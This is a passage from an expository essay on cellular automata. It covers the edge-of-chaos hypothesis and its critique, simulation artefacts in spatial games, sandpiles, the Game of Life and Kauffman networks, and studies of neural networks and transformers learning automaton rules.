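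A specially constructed row makes this argument exact. It is possible to arrange 128 cells in a ring so that each of the 128 neighbourhoods occurs exactly once, and 64 of the cells are then 1s. Somewhere in the ring is a run of seven 1s. Insert one more 1 into that run, and the ring has 129 cells, of which 65 are 1s. The neighbourhood 1111111 now occurs twice, and every other neighbourhood still occurs once. Any rule that solves the task must turn 1111111 into a 1, since otherwise a row of all 1s would not stay that way. The number of 1s in the next row is therefore

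128λ + 1.

For λ = 0.25 this is 33, so the majority changes from 1s to 0s in the step. If the rule then classifies the second row correctly, it gets the first one wrong. The same happens for every λ below 1/2, and swapping 0s and 1s gives the same result for every λ above it. No rule with λ other than 1/2 can therefore be right every time, and rules with λ = 1/2 also fail on some rows. Mitchell and colleagues expected good approximate solutions to have λ near 1/2 too, with rules making more errors the further their λ is from 1/2.

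The GKL rule fits this prediction. Its designers wanted an automaton that would keep working even if cells sometimes updated wrongly, and were not trying to solve the density task. Under their rule, a cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to its left. A cell in state 1 does the same with the cells to its right. A 0 therefore becomes a 1 only if both of the other cells are 1s, which is true in 16 of the 64 neighbourhoods with a 0 in the centre. A 1 stays a 1 unless both of the others are 0s, so it survives in 48 of the other 64. In total, 64 of the 128 entries give 1, so λ is exactly 1/2. This value does not guarantee success, since the simple majority rule also has λ = 1/2 and never solves the task.

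The genetic algorithm had its own bias towards 1/2. About 16 million times as many rule tables have λ = 1/2 as have λ = 1/4, so random changes tend to move a population towards the middle. When Mitchell and colleagues chose the survivors at random instead of by fitness, most of the population drifted to the region around 1/2 within ten generations. The clustering in their experiment is therefore only partial evidence about which rules compute well, and the argument from symmetry supports their conclusion more strongly.

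Selection did have one effect that drift could not explain, the dip at 1/2 between the two peaks. Most of the evolved rules relied on a shortcut. Those with low λ turned the whole row to 0 unless it contained a large enough block of 1s, which they expanded to fill the row. A low λ made the rule less likely to create such a block by accident. Rules with high λ used the same shortcut with 0s and 1s swapped. Whichever version appeared first in a run usually took over the population, which kept the algorithm from finding balanced rules like GKL.

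### What the re-examination claimed

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that Packard's experiment, the only published one that had directly linked λ to computational ability, did not support that link. They considered the edge-of-chaos hypothesis false if it means that every rule capable of complex computation lies near a transition value of λ, citing the density task as a counterexample. If the hypothesis is about average rules, they thought that nobody had yet defined "average behaviour", "computational capability" or the edge of chaos precisely enough to test it.

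They did not claim to have refuted the general idea. The Game of Life, which is universal, has λ = 140/512, or about 0.27, close to a transition value, but Langton himself had said that such examples do not establish a general correlation. The evidence from other kinds of system was better. In *Computation at the Onset of Chaos*, one of the best results in favour of the broader idea, Crutchfield and Young (1990) linked significant computation to the border between order and chaos. They studied the sequences of numbers that a simple formula produces, and found that describing these sequences suddenly requires a more powerful type of machine exactly where chaos begins. Crutchfield was also an author of the critique.

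According to the critique, the density task is also a poor test of the claim, because the best value of λ depends on the task. With a threshold other than one half, for example, the best value would be different. A single task therefore can't show that one region of λ is good for computation in general.

### Computing with particles

In later experiments, the genetic algorithm occasionally found a better strategy than expanding blocks. Crutchfield and colleagues ran it 300 times, again with populations of 100 rules. In 11 runs, the best rules turned almost every row to the same state regardless of the input. In 280 runs, the best rules expanded blocks, and in the remaining nine, they computed with particles, the moving boundaries that carry signals in Crutchfield and Mitchell's 1995 automaton.

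The best particle rule first turns each part of the row into the state that is more common there. The boundary stays put where a region of 1s on the left meets a region of 0s on the right. If the 0s are on the left and the 1s on the right, a checkerboard pattern appears between them. Because the pattern grows at the same speed in both directions, it reaches the far end of the smaller region first and cuts that region off, which lets the larger one expand. Repeating this over longer and longer distances usually leaves the ring in the majority state.

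Crutchfield and colleagues tested the rules on 10,000 rows in which each cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a row of 149 such cells, the number of 1s is usually within about a dozen of half, so these rows are much harder to classify than the ones used to calculate fitness in 1993. The scores therefore can't be compared with the earlier 0.95. The values of λ below come from counting the 1s in the published rule tables.

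| Strategy | λ | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.34 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always 1 | 0.59 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| Expand blocks of 0s | 0.57 | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Expand blocks of 1s | 0.42 | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Particles, first rule | 0.49 | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Particles, second rule | 0.53 | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

The block-expanding rules fall almost to chance on long rings, because a long row is likely to contain a large block of either state, whichever state is in the majority. The particle rules stay more accurate. The best of them has 63 entries out of 128 that give 1, almost exactly the number expected from the symmetry argument. The rule closest to a transition region performs no better than chance. Six rules are a small sample, but they show no advantage for the transition values. The best known rules of this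 type, from other searches, score about 0.85 on 149 cells.

Particles also weaken Langton's reason for ruling out the chaotic region. Under Rule 18, the rows look random, but in most stretches every second cell is 0 and only the others vary. James Hanson and Crutchfield filtered out those stretches and found particles moving through what remained. Statistics that measure only randomness would miss them. A rule classed as chaotic may produce organised structures that could carry information.

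### A citation that reverses the result

The 1993 paper criticised the hypothesis, but a later AI paper cites it as support. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the output of elementary automata and reported that complex but not excessively chaotic output was the most useful. In their related-work section, they name Langton's study, Packard's study and the 1993 re-examination as a theoretical foundation, and summarise the re-examination as "finding that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable of complex tasks".

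The summary cites *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* for a finding that the paper argued against. The paper's abstract reports "very different results" from Packard's and suggests that his interpretation "is not correct". In its experiments, the evolved rules clustered away from the transition regions, and the best rule for the task had λ = 1/2.

The error does not invalidate the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which did not use λ and mostly measured complexity by how far an automaton's output could be compressed and by Wolfram's classes. Langton wanted to know which automata can compute, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which automata produce good training data for a neural network. An automaton can be good at a computation and still produce poor training data. The GKL rule, for example, is good at the density task, but it soon reaches a row of identical cells, after which a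 network has almost nothing to learn from it. Even if Langton had been right about automata, it would not follow that a network learns most from data produced at the edge of chaos.

The correction mainly affects how much prior support the idea seems to have. A reader of the related-work section would count three earlier studies in favour, but one of them disputes another. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) cites the paper by Zhang and colleagues, so some AI researchers now learn about the older work secondhand.

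### What later work supports

The idea has a clearer basis in random Boolean networks. These resemble two-state automata, but each node reads *K* nodes chosen at random and has its own random table. Let *p* be the probability that an entry in a table is 1, which makes it the counterpart of λ. Flipping one input changes a node's output if the two relevant entries differ, and the probability of that is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Each node affects *K* others on average, so one flipped node causes an average of

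2*p*(1 − *p*)*K*

flips at the next step. Below 1, disturbances tend to die out, and above 1 they tend to spread. With *p* = 1/2, the critical value is *K* = 2. The calculation works because the wiring and tables are random. In the GKL rule, the position of every entry matters, and its λ alone would not reveal that it settles into a uniform row.

Researchers have tested such networks in reservoir computing, in which an input disturbs a fixed system and training adjusts only a simple readout of the system's state. According to Glover and colleagues' review of earlier work, one group found that networks with varying numbers of inputs per node did best at the critical value, an average of two. Another group, using networks in which every node had the same number of inputs, placed the critical value at three. These results give some support to the view that networks near the border compute well,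 but the two groups put the border in different places.

Glover and colleagues compared elementary automata with networks that used the same rules but random wiring. The task was to store five bits and reproduce them after a delay. The automata generally did better. Random wiring made the networks slightly more sensitive to small changes but also caused more disturbances to disappear, and Glover and colleagues inferred that the critical range had narrowed. They treated the advantage of the edge of chaos as a theoretical assumption and did not set out to prove it. Earlier researchers had found that some of the more orderly rules could solve even a stricter version of the memory test, which trained the readout on only two or three of the 32 possible inputs. The task requires a system to preserve information, which an orderly rule can do without being near chaos.

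## Simulation results that turned out to be artefacts

Packard's rules probably gathered near the transition values because of some setting in his genetic algorithm, although nobody found out which. A result is an artefact if it comes from a choice in the simulation's set-up rather than from the phenomenon under study. Later researchers did find the choice responsible for artefacts in some other well-known simulations. The choices discussed below are the order of updates, the physics left out of a model, the size of the grid, and the number of starting states.

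### Update order and the survival of cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Martin Nowak and Robert May used a version in which two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets *b* points, with *b* between 1 and 2, and everyone else gets nothing. Defecting scores more than cooperating against a cooperator and the same against a defector, so defectors take over any population in which everyone plays everyone else.

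In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Nowak and May put the players on a square grid instead. In each generation, every player played against its eight neighbours and itself and added up its points. Then every player simultaneously copied the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely, in patterns that kept changing. For *b* between 1.8 and 2, the share of cooperators settled near 32 per cent from almost any starting grid. The mathematician Karl Sigmund took the results as evidence that territoriality favours cooperation among living things.

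The patterns form because defectors spread at corners while cooperators spread along straight edges, as an example with *b* = 1.9 shows. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9. A single defector among them scores 8 × 1.9 = 15.2, so its eight neighbours copy it. Each corner of the resulting 3 × 3 block touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, which is still more than 9, so the block grows to 5 × 5. The defector in the middle of each side now touches only three cooperators and scores 5.7. The cooperators facing it score 6, so it switches back to cooperating.

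In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that the members of natural populations seldom all change at the same instant. They repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a 99 × 99 grid with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updates, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When they instead updated one randomly chosen player at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

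At a long straight edge, the cooperators can advance if the whole row of defectors switches together, but not if the players switch one by one. If one defector switches to cooperation while the others wait, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators and score 7.6. The new cooperator scores only 4, and its best-scoring cooperative neighbour scores 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next turn.

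Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation* (1994) that cooperators and defectors can also coexist when players interact in continuous time. The two findings are compatible, because Huberman and Glance had tested a single game. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez compared the two update schemes over a wide range of payoffs, with 10,000 players in each population. When players copied their best-scoring neighbour, the choice of scheme mattered much only in one small region of payoffs, which includes the game Huberman and Glance used. When players picked a neighbour at random and copied it with a probability that depended on the difference in scores, the choice of scheme made almost no difference.

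The copying rule mattered much more. Researchers had disagreed about whether a grid helps or hinders cooperation in the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Roca and colleagues found that the two sides had used different copying rules. The grid helps cooperation until the temptation to defect reaches about 1.7 if players copy the best neighbour, but only until about 1.15 with the random rule.

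Huberman and Glance also found that cooperation can survive without simultaneous updates. When they updated players one at a time but used out-of-date scores, longer delays preserved more cooperation. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied schemes between the two extremes and reported evidence of an abrupt transition. A modeller who doesn't know how the real population updates should therefore try several schemes, including intermediate ones. The corresponding choice in an AI study is the training schedule, such as the order of the training examples and how many the network processes before each parameter update.

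### Sandpiles and real grains

Physicists call a system critical when it is exactly at a continuous phase transition, where fluctuations occur on all scales. Reaching that point normally requires tuning the temperature or some other quantity. In 1987, Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach it without tuning, and called this self-organised criticality. Their example was a cellular automaton known as the sandpile model.

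Each cell of a square grid holds a number of grains. Creutz, in *Cellular automata and self organized criticality*, gives the rule: a cell with four or more grains topples, which means that it loses four grains and each of its four neighbours gains one. Grains that would land outside the grid disappear. A toppling can push neighbouring cells over the limit, so one added grain may set off an avalanche. Here is a small one on a 3 × 3 grid, after a grain lands on the central cell and raises it from 3 to 4:

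| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain added | 1 3 2 | 3 4 1 | 0 2 1 |
| Step 1 | 1 4 2 | 4 0 2 | 0 3 1 |
| Step 2 | 3 0 3 | 0 2 2 | 1 3 1 |

The central cell topples in step 1 and brings two of its neighbours to four grains. Both topple in step 2, and each loses one grain over the edge. No cell then has more than three grains, so the avalanche ends after three topplings.

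To study avalanches, researchers run the model until it is stable, drop a grain on a random cell, wait until nothing moves, and repeat this many times. According to a textbook from Green Tea Press, most grains cause no toppling at all, but a few set off avalanches that affect a substantial part of the grid. Creutz reports that the probability of an avalanche with *s* topplings is roughly proportional to

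*s*^(−1.07).

Under this formula, an avalanche of 20 topplings is a little less than half as likely as one of 10, and one of 2,000 is less likely than one of 1,000 by the same factor. This relationship is called a power law, and it means that avalanches have no typical size. The model produces this result without tuning, because grains accumulate when the pile is too low and large avalanches carry grains over the edge when it is too high.

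Bak and his colleagues presented the model as a general explanation of why many natural systems fluctuate on all scales. Other researchers applied the idea to earthquakes, traffic and the stock market. It was less clear that the model described real sand. Heinrich Jaeger, Chu-heng Liu and Sidney Nagel (1989), in *Relaxation at the Angle of Repose*, slowly turned a drum of loose grains and saw large slides at fairly regular intervals. Glen Held and colleagues (1990), in *Experimental Study of Critical-Mass Fluctuations in an Evolving Sandpile*, added sand to a pile on a balance and recorded changes in its mass. Small piles had avalanches of many sizes, as the model predicts, but large piles built up for a long time and then slid all at once.

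In *Avalanche Dynamics in a Pile of Rice* (1996), Vidar Frette and colleagues tested whether grain shape affects the avalanches in a pile. They fed rice slowly into the narrow gap between two upright plates, photographed the side of the pile, and calculated from its changing outline how much energy each avalanche released. With long, thin grains, avalanche sizes followed a power law. With rounder grains, avalanches had a characteristic size, and very large ones were much rarer than a power law would predict. Frette and colleagues concluded that self-organised criticality depends on how the grains lose energy, and so is less universal than its proponents had supposed.

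The model cannot represent this difference. A toppled grain in the automaton moves one cell and stops, whereas a real grain can gather speed and knock others loose. Long grains of rice slide and catch on one another, losing most of their momentum, but rounder grains roll. Creutz also notes that the number in a cell resembles the height of the sand in some ways and its slope in others, without fully matching either.

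The sandpile simulation was sound, and its avalanches do vary enormously in size. The mistake was to infer that real sand behaves the same way. More simulations could not have exposed this mistake, because only measurements of the real system can show which details matter. In an AI study, this means measuring how a system behaves in deployment, which may differ from how it behaves in a simulation or a test.

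### Grid size and the Game of Life

Bak, Chen and Creutz (1989), in *Self-organized criticality in the 'Game of Life'*, claimed that Conway's automaton organises itself into a critical state too. From a random start, the Game of Life usually settles into small scattered patterns that stand still or oscillate. Disturbing the grid then causes a burst of activity before it settles again. The time *T* it took to settle seemed to follow a power law, with probabilities proportional to *T*^(−1.6).

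The claim was important because some physicists suspected that self-organised criticality required a conserved quantity. Toppling, for example, preserves the number of grains except at the edge of the grid. The Game of Life conserves nothing, as live cells appear and vanish. Bak and colleagues concluded that the suspicion was wrong and that the theory could therefore apply to many natural systems without a conserved quantity.

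Bennett and Bourzutschky (1991), in *'Life' not critical?*, pointed out that this power law implies an infinite average settling time, because very long disturbances are not rare enough to keep the average finite. The average on a finite grid is finite, but it should keep rising as the grid gets larger. When they tested larger grids, the average stopped rising. Another group then tried grids of up to 1,024 cells on a side and found no sign of the average levelling off.

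Blok and Bergersen (1997), in *Effect of boundary conditions on scaling in the "game of Life"*, traced the contradiction to the edges of the grid. Some researchers had joined opposite edges, so that the grid had no border, and others had surrounded it with cells that were always dead. Blok and Bergersen tried both, making 10,000 small disturbances on a grid and waiting each time for it to settle. The fraction of disturbances that lasted at least *t* steps closely fitted

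*t*^(−0.377) × *e*^(−*t*/*c*).

The first factor is a power law, and the second makes disturbances that last much longer than *c* steps far rarer than they would be under the power law alone. In a critical system, *c* would keep growing with the grid. On grids with joined edges, *c* grew only until the side reached about 128 cells, then stayed at about 1,905 steps. Simulations on smaller grids alone would have shown the growth expected of a critical system.

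On grids with dead borders, *c* was still growing at 512 cells on a side, the largest size Blok and Bergersen tried. But it had reached only about 1,685 steps, less than the limit they had found with joined edges. They estimated that a fair test might need grids of more than 1,100 cells on a side, in which case even the grid with 1,024 cells on a side was too small to settle the question.

A different type of measurement later gave almost the same limit. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, filled grids at random with 30 per cent live cells instead of disturbing settled grids. They measured how fast the density fell to its final value of about 2.9 per cent, averaging over at least 10,000 starting grids for each size. On large grids, the excess over the final density fell as a power law between about step 10 and step 1,000, and exponentially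 after about step 2,000. The time scale of the exponential decline grew with grid size but levelled off at about 1,800 steps once the side exceeded about 180 cells. Cornu and Hilhorst concluded that the Game of Life is close to critical but not critical. Creutz, an author of the original claim, has described the evidence for that claim as "limited".

Reia and Kinouchi (2014), in *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse*, offer an explanation of why it comes so close. Let *ρ* be the fraction of live cells, and suppose that cells are alive or dead independently of one another. Under Conway's rule, the new density is the probability of three live neighbours plus the probability that a cell is alive and has two:

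56*ρ*³(1 − *ρ*)⁵ + 28*ρ*³(1 − *ρ*)⁶.

At a density of *ρ* = 0.37, the predicted density at the next step is again 0.37, so the population should persist. It does in simulations where each cell's neighbours are eight cells chosen at random at every step. On an ordinary grid, empty patches form by chance and spread into the live areas around them until only about 3 per cent of the cells are alive. Reia and Kinouchi estimated the growth factor of empty space at the border of a patch as 1.006, where 1 would mean that the patches neither grow nor shrink. The patches therefore grow very slowly, which may be why a small grid looks critical.

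True critical points do seem to exist under a rule close to the Game of Life's. In *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model*, Akgün, Yan and colleagues (2024) let a cell take values between 0 and 1 and move only part of the way towards its next state. When cells move all the way, the rule is Conway's. They found critical points where cells move 87.5 per cent and about 86 per cent of the way. Between 87.5 and 100 per cent, the grid settles down much as it does in the Game of Life. When they varied the size of the grid, the first critical point stayed where it was, and the second shifted from 86.06 per cent on a grid with 1,024 cells on a side to an estimated 86.13 per cent on an infinite one.

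A modeller who finds a power law should check whether its cut-off keeps moving as the grid grows, and whether the result depends on how the edges are treated. In AI research, model size corresponds to grid size, and a trend among small networks may stop at a size nobody has tried.

### Missing attractors in Kauffman's networks

In 1969, the biologist Stuart Kauffman modelled how genes switch one another on and off using random Boolean networks of *N* genes, each with two inputs. Like an automaton on a finite ring, such a network must eventually repeat a state and then cycle forever. Researchers call this cycle an attractor, and it may consist of a single unchanging state.

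Kauffman proposed that attractors correspond to cell types. A liver cell and a nerve cell contain the same genes but have different ones switched on, much as one network can settle into different attractors. In his simulations, the typical number of attractors grew roughly as √*N*. Biologists long believed that humans had about 100,000 genes, which would give about 316 attractors, close to the 250 or so human cell types they had counted. The numbers for other organisms seemed to follow a similar curve.

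But Kauffman had not counted all the attractors. A network of 100 genes has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, far too many to try. He and others started each network from a limited number of random states and counted the different attractors it reached. This search easily finds an attractor that many starting states lead to, but will probably miss one that few lead to.

A search from random starting states can miss most of a network's attractors. If half of all starting states lead to one attractor and the other half are divided equally among 500 more, each of the 500 attracts one state in a thousand. A search from 200 random starts would have a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, chance of missing any particular one of the 500. On average, it would find about 92 of the 501 attractors, and a researcher could not tell from that total that most were missing.

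In *Superpolynomial Growth in the Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein (2003) calculated the average number of cycles of each length over all possible networks, without sampling. For a given length, this average grows as a power of *N* in large networks, and the exponent increases without limit as the cycles get longer. The average number of attractors therefore grows faster than any power of *N*, including √*N*.

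This proof is about the average number of attractors, which a few networks with enormous numbers of them can pull up, whereas Kauffman had reported the median. It therefore doesn't rule out slower growth in a typical network. But it shows that random starts had missed a great many attractors, so the totals they produced could not support the comparison with cell types. That comparison has also changed because humans turned out to have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, whose square root is about 141.

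Researchers can estimate how much a sample has missed from the number of items that turned up exactly once, using a method due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. In the imaginary network above, about 82 of the 200 starts would reach an attractor that no other start reached. Dividing 82 by 200 gives an estimate that 41 per cent of all starting states lead to unseen attractors, which is almost exactly right. AI studies usually sample a few training runs with different random seeds, and ten runs have about an 82 per cent chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run in 50.

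The corrected count also depends on the update scheme. Huberman and Glance had already listed Kauffman's model among those that might mislead biologists because they update everything at once. In *Dynamics of Critical Kauffman Networks under Asynchronous Stochastic Update* (2005), Florian Greil and Barbara Drossel updated the genes one at a time in random order and showed that the average number of attractors then grows only as a power of *N*. Samuelsson and Troein had proved faster growth for networks in which all the genes switch at the same time, but real genes do not switch in step.

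## Neural networks that learn an automaton's rules

Kauffman's counts went wrong because nobody knew how many attractors there were to find. An automaton's rule table specifies exactly how it updates, so researchers can check what a neural network has learned against it. Several groups have trained networks on the output of automata, usually without showing them the rule, to see whether the networks recover the process that produced the data or only something that resembles it. People ask the same question about language models, but nobody has a comparable rule table for text.

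### Checking a network against a known rule

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose the data consists of single steps of Rule 110, all from rows without three consecutive 1s. Rule 238 differs from Rule 110 only in turning the neighbourhood 111 into a 1, so a network that had learned Rule 238 would make no mistakes in training. It would make its first mistake on a row with three consecutive 1s, and an experimenter who knows Rule 110's table would know to test it on such a row.

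The usual score, the percentage of cells predicted correctly, can also hide errors. If a network predicts eight successive grids of 64 cells and gets each cell right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it has about a 60 per cent chance (0.999⁵¹²) of getting all 512 right. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) counts a prediction as correct only if it is exactly right, because a near miss may mean that the system has modelled the process incorrectly. Its program, which searches for a simple theory that explains a sequence, scored 97.3 per cent by this measure on tasks from the 256 elementary automata.

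*Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020) points out that anyone with two consecutive states of an automaton can simply read off its rule as a look-up table. This works because they already know that an automaton produced the data and which cells count as neighbours. A general-purpose network has to learn those facts too, and it may learn a different method. Zhang and colleagues noted that their networks could have predicted each row by applying eight table entries to the row before. Yet the networks trained on more complex rules paid more attention to rows further back, which the rule does not use.

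### Small networks and the Game of Life

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, started from a solution they had built by hand. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights around every cell of a grid, and it has only 25 weights. Let *N* be the number of live neighbours and *c* the state of the cell, 1 if alive and 0 if dead. The network computes two sums and replaces any negative result with 0:

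*A* = *N* + *c*/10 − 3

*B* = *N* + *c* − 2

It then computes *B* − 10*A*, again replaces a negative result with 0, and outputs "alive" if the answer is 1 and "dead" if it is 0. The cases around the two thresholds show why this works:

| Cell | Live neighbours | *A* | *B* | *B* − 10*A* | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
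| Alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Alive |
| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | −8 | Dead |
| Alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | Dead |

*B* detects that a cell has enough neighbours, and *A* cancels it when there are too many.

Springer and Kenyon then gave 64 networks of exactly this shape random starting weights and trained each on a million random grids of 32 × 32 cells. Only three of them, about 4.7 per cent, learned the rule. None of the smallest networks learned to predict two or more steps ahead, even though they were given correspondingly more layers. Networks with three times the minimum number of filters learned to predict one step ahead in more than half of cases. Reaching that success rate for two steps took four times the minimum, and for three to five steps even 24 times the minimum was not enough to reach one half.

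The small networks were also fragile. When Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to success, reversed the sign of one, and trained again, about a fifth of the new attempts failed. The share of live cells in the training grids mattered too. With 35 per cent of cells alive, 14 per cent of the smallest networks learned the rule, about three times the rate with 30 per cent alive. Springer and Kenyon's explanation, known as the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that training works when some part of the network happens to start near a solution, so a larger network has more chances to succeed.

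Later papers suggest that the Game of Life is an awkward choice for this type of network. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) points out that the output has to rise and then fall as the number of live neighbours increases, and reports that networks built from polynomials learn a single step much more easily. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) sampled 2,560 other two-dimensional automata and found that the course of training depended on the rule's entropy, which is highest when the rule table has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Predicting several steps of the Game of Life has remained hard for the smallest networks, however, and *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) did not manage to train any of them to predict three or more.

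The experiments show that a network may fail to learn a rule in training even when it is able to represent that rule. Extra parameters helped in the same experiments, and large language models have billions of them, so the results don't imply that these models cannot learn such rules.

### Transformers that predict automata

A convolutional network is built to process each cell together with its neighbours. In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) removed this advantage by writing each grid as a line of text and training a transformer to continue the line with the next grid. The training set held 10,000 pairs of grids, each with 32 × 32 cells and opposite edges joined. After about 20 passes through this set, the model predicted at least 99.9 per cent of cells correctly, which is at most about one error per grid on average.

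The main test was to feed LifeGPT's predictions back to it, step after step. Seven of the ten runs stayed correct throughout, but two of those were trivial because their starting grids were entirely dead or entirely alive, and both are empty from the next step on. In the other three runs, errors spread until the predicted grids looked little like the true ones. Two of these failures began with an error in a single cell. One of the three, the R pentomino, went wrong at the fifth grid. Berkovich and Buehler concluded that LifeGPT approximates the rule very well but does not implement it.

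Berkovich and Buehler also trained a version on grids in which about half the cells were alive, with one other training setting changed as well. Its accuracy was above 99.5 per cent on similar or denser grids, but dropped below 80 per cent on some grids with between 10 and 30 per cent of cells alive. The model had learned a substitute for the rules that worked on grids like those in its training data. They suspected that it had seen too few births, but births are not rare in a half-full grid, where dead cells with exactly three live neighbours make up about 11 per cent of all cells. A shortage of neighbourhoods with at most one live neighbour seems a likelier cause. These surround about half the cells in a grid that is 20 per cent alive, but only 3.5 per cent of the cells in a half-full one.

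LifeGPT learned a single rule. In *AutomataGPT*, Berkovich, David and Buehler (2025) trained a transformer on 100 two-dimensional rules and tested it on rules it had not seen, using 16 × 16 grids with joined edges. Given a new rule and a grid, the model predicted the whole next grid correctly 98.5 per cent of the time. It could also infer the rule from the grids. Applying the inferred rule gave the correct next grid in up to 96 per cent of cases, but the rule was exactly right in only 82 per cent. The difference comes from inferred rules that fit the grids tested but would fail on others. Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, because the model cannot infer what a rule does with neighbourhoods that are missing from the grid.

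*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tested networks only on runs that gave complete evidence of the rule. It used 8 × 8 grids with joined edges and rules that determine a cell's next state from its current state and its number of live neighbours. There are 18 combinations of state and neighbour count, and therefore 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. The networks trained on half of them. In the main test, a network received eight grids produced by one of the other rules and had to predict the next eight with every cell correct.

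A convolutional network got 96.3 per cent of cells right but completed only 18.9 per cent of the runs. A version of LifeGPT got 99.8 per cent of cells right and completed 64.2 per cent. Making a standard transformer larger did not reliably help:

| Transformer | Parameters | Runs completed, Game of Life | Runs completed, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.17 million | 100% | 25.8% |
| 4 layers | 0.93 million | 100% | 85.6% |
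| 6 layers | 2.87 million | 100% | 37.3% |
| 8 layers | 6.58 million | 100% | 52.7% |
| 2 layers, with earlier neighbourhood attached | 0.17 million | 100% | 99.9% |

These are averages over three training runs. At the two largest sizes, one run in three never did better than a crude guess that didn't depend on the evidence.

The last row of the table comes from Guo and Liu's analysis of what the task requires. To predict a cell under an unknown rule, a network has to identify the cell's state and number of live neighbours, find an earlier cell in the same situation, and copy that cell's next state. An induction head in a language model does much the same when it finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies the word that followed. In the automaton, though, the situation and its outcome are in different grids, and the standard transformers did not reliably learn to connect them. Guo and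 Liu put the two together by attaching each cell's neighbourhood in the previous grid to that cell. This added 704 parameters to the two-layer transformer and almost solved the task. Another design, which stored each situation with its outcome, was exact in every run with only 2,600 parameters.

A different weakness came from writing the grid as a line of text. A small transformer using a common method of encoding positions along the line completed only 39.1 per cent of runs, even for the Game of Life. Of its errors, 95 per cent were in the 28 cells along the edges, where neighbours on the grid are furthest apart in the text. Encoding each cell's row and column separately raised the completion rate to 100 per cent.

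Guo and Liu's results explain these failures fairly clearly, because the information was available to the transformers and rearranging it slightly was enough to correct the failures. But their test worlds have no noise, and the evidence always determines the answer. Without their filter, about a third of the runs would have contained a situation whose outcome the network had never seen. Text is full of such gaps, and a language model has to fill them from what it learned elsewhere.

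*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) deliberately hides some entries of the rule table by never scoring the network's predictions for those neighbourhoods. The network can still learn the hidden entries indirectly, because a wrong value at a hidden position leads to errors at later positions that are scored. One of the test rules is Rule 150, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. Changing any one of these cells reverses the output, so a network that guessed a hidden entry from the most similar neighbourhoods would always be wrong. The paper reports that transformers can recover hidden entries, and presents this as proof that they do more than interpolate between examples.

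Predicting several steps at once is harder, and the number of layers matters. *Exploring Model Depth and Data Complexity Through the Lens of Cellular Automata* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with the same number of parameters and found that deeper ones consistently predicted elementary automata better, and that complex rules required more depth. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), a four-layer transformer learned to predict the next state under varying rules but was less able to predict further ahead. *Beyond memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2025) improved multi-step predictions by letting the network reuse its layers or write out intermediate steps, which increases its effective depth. This is expected for rules without a shortcut, because the steps have to happen in order and each layer can do only a limited amount of work.

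### A board inside an Othello model

The closest comparison outside automata is the transformer trained on Othello moves. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The moves so far determine the board, but working it out requires tracking every change of colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on about 20 million lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible openings did almost as well on those games, so memorisation does not explain the result.

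Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained transformer. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe read a slightly different board. The transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that cannot occur in a real game. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that a much simpler probe works if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

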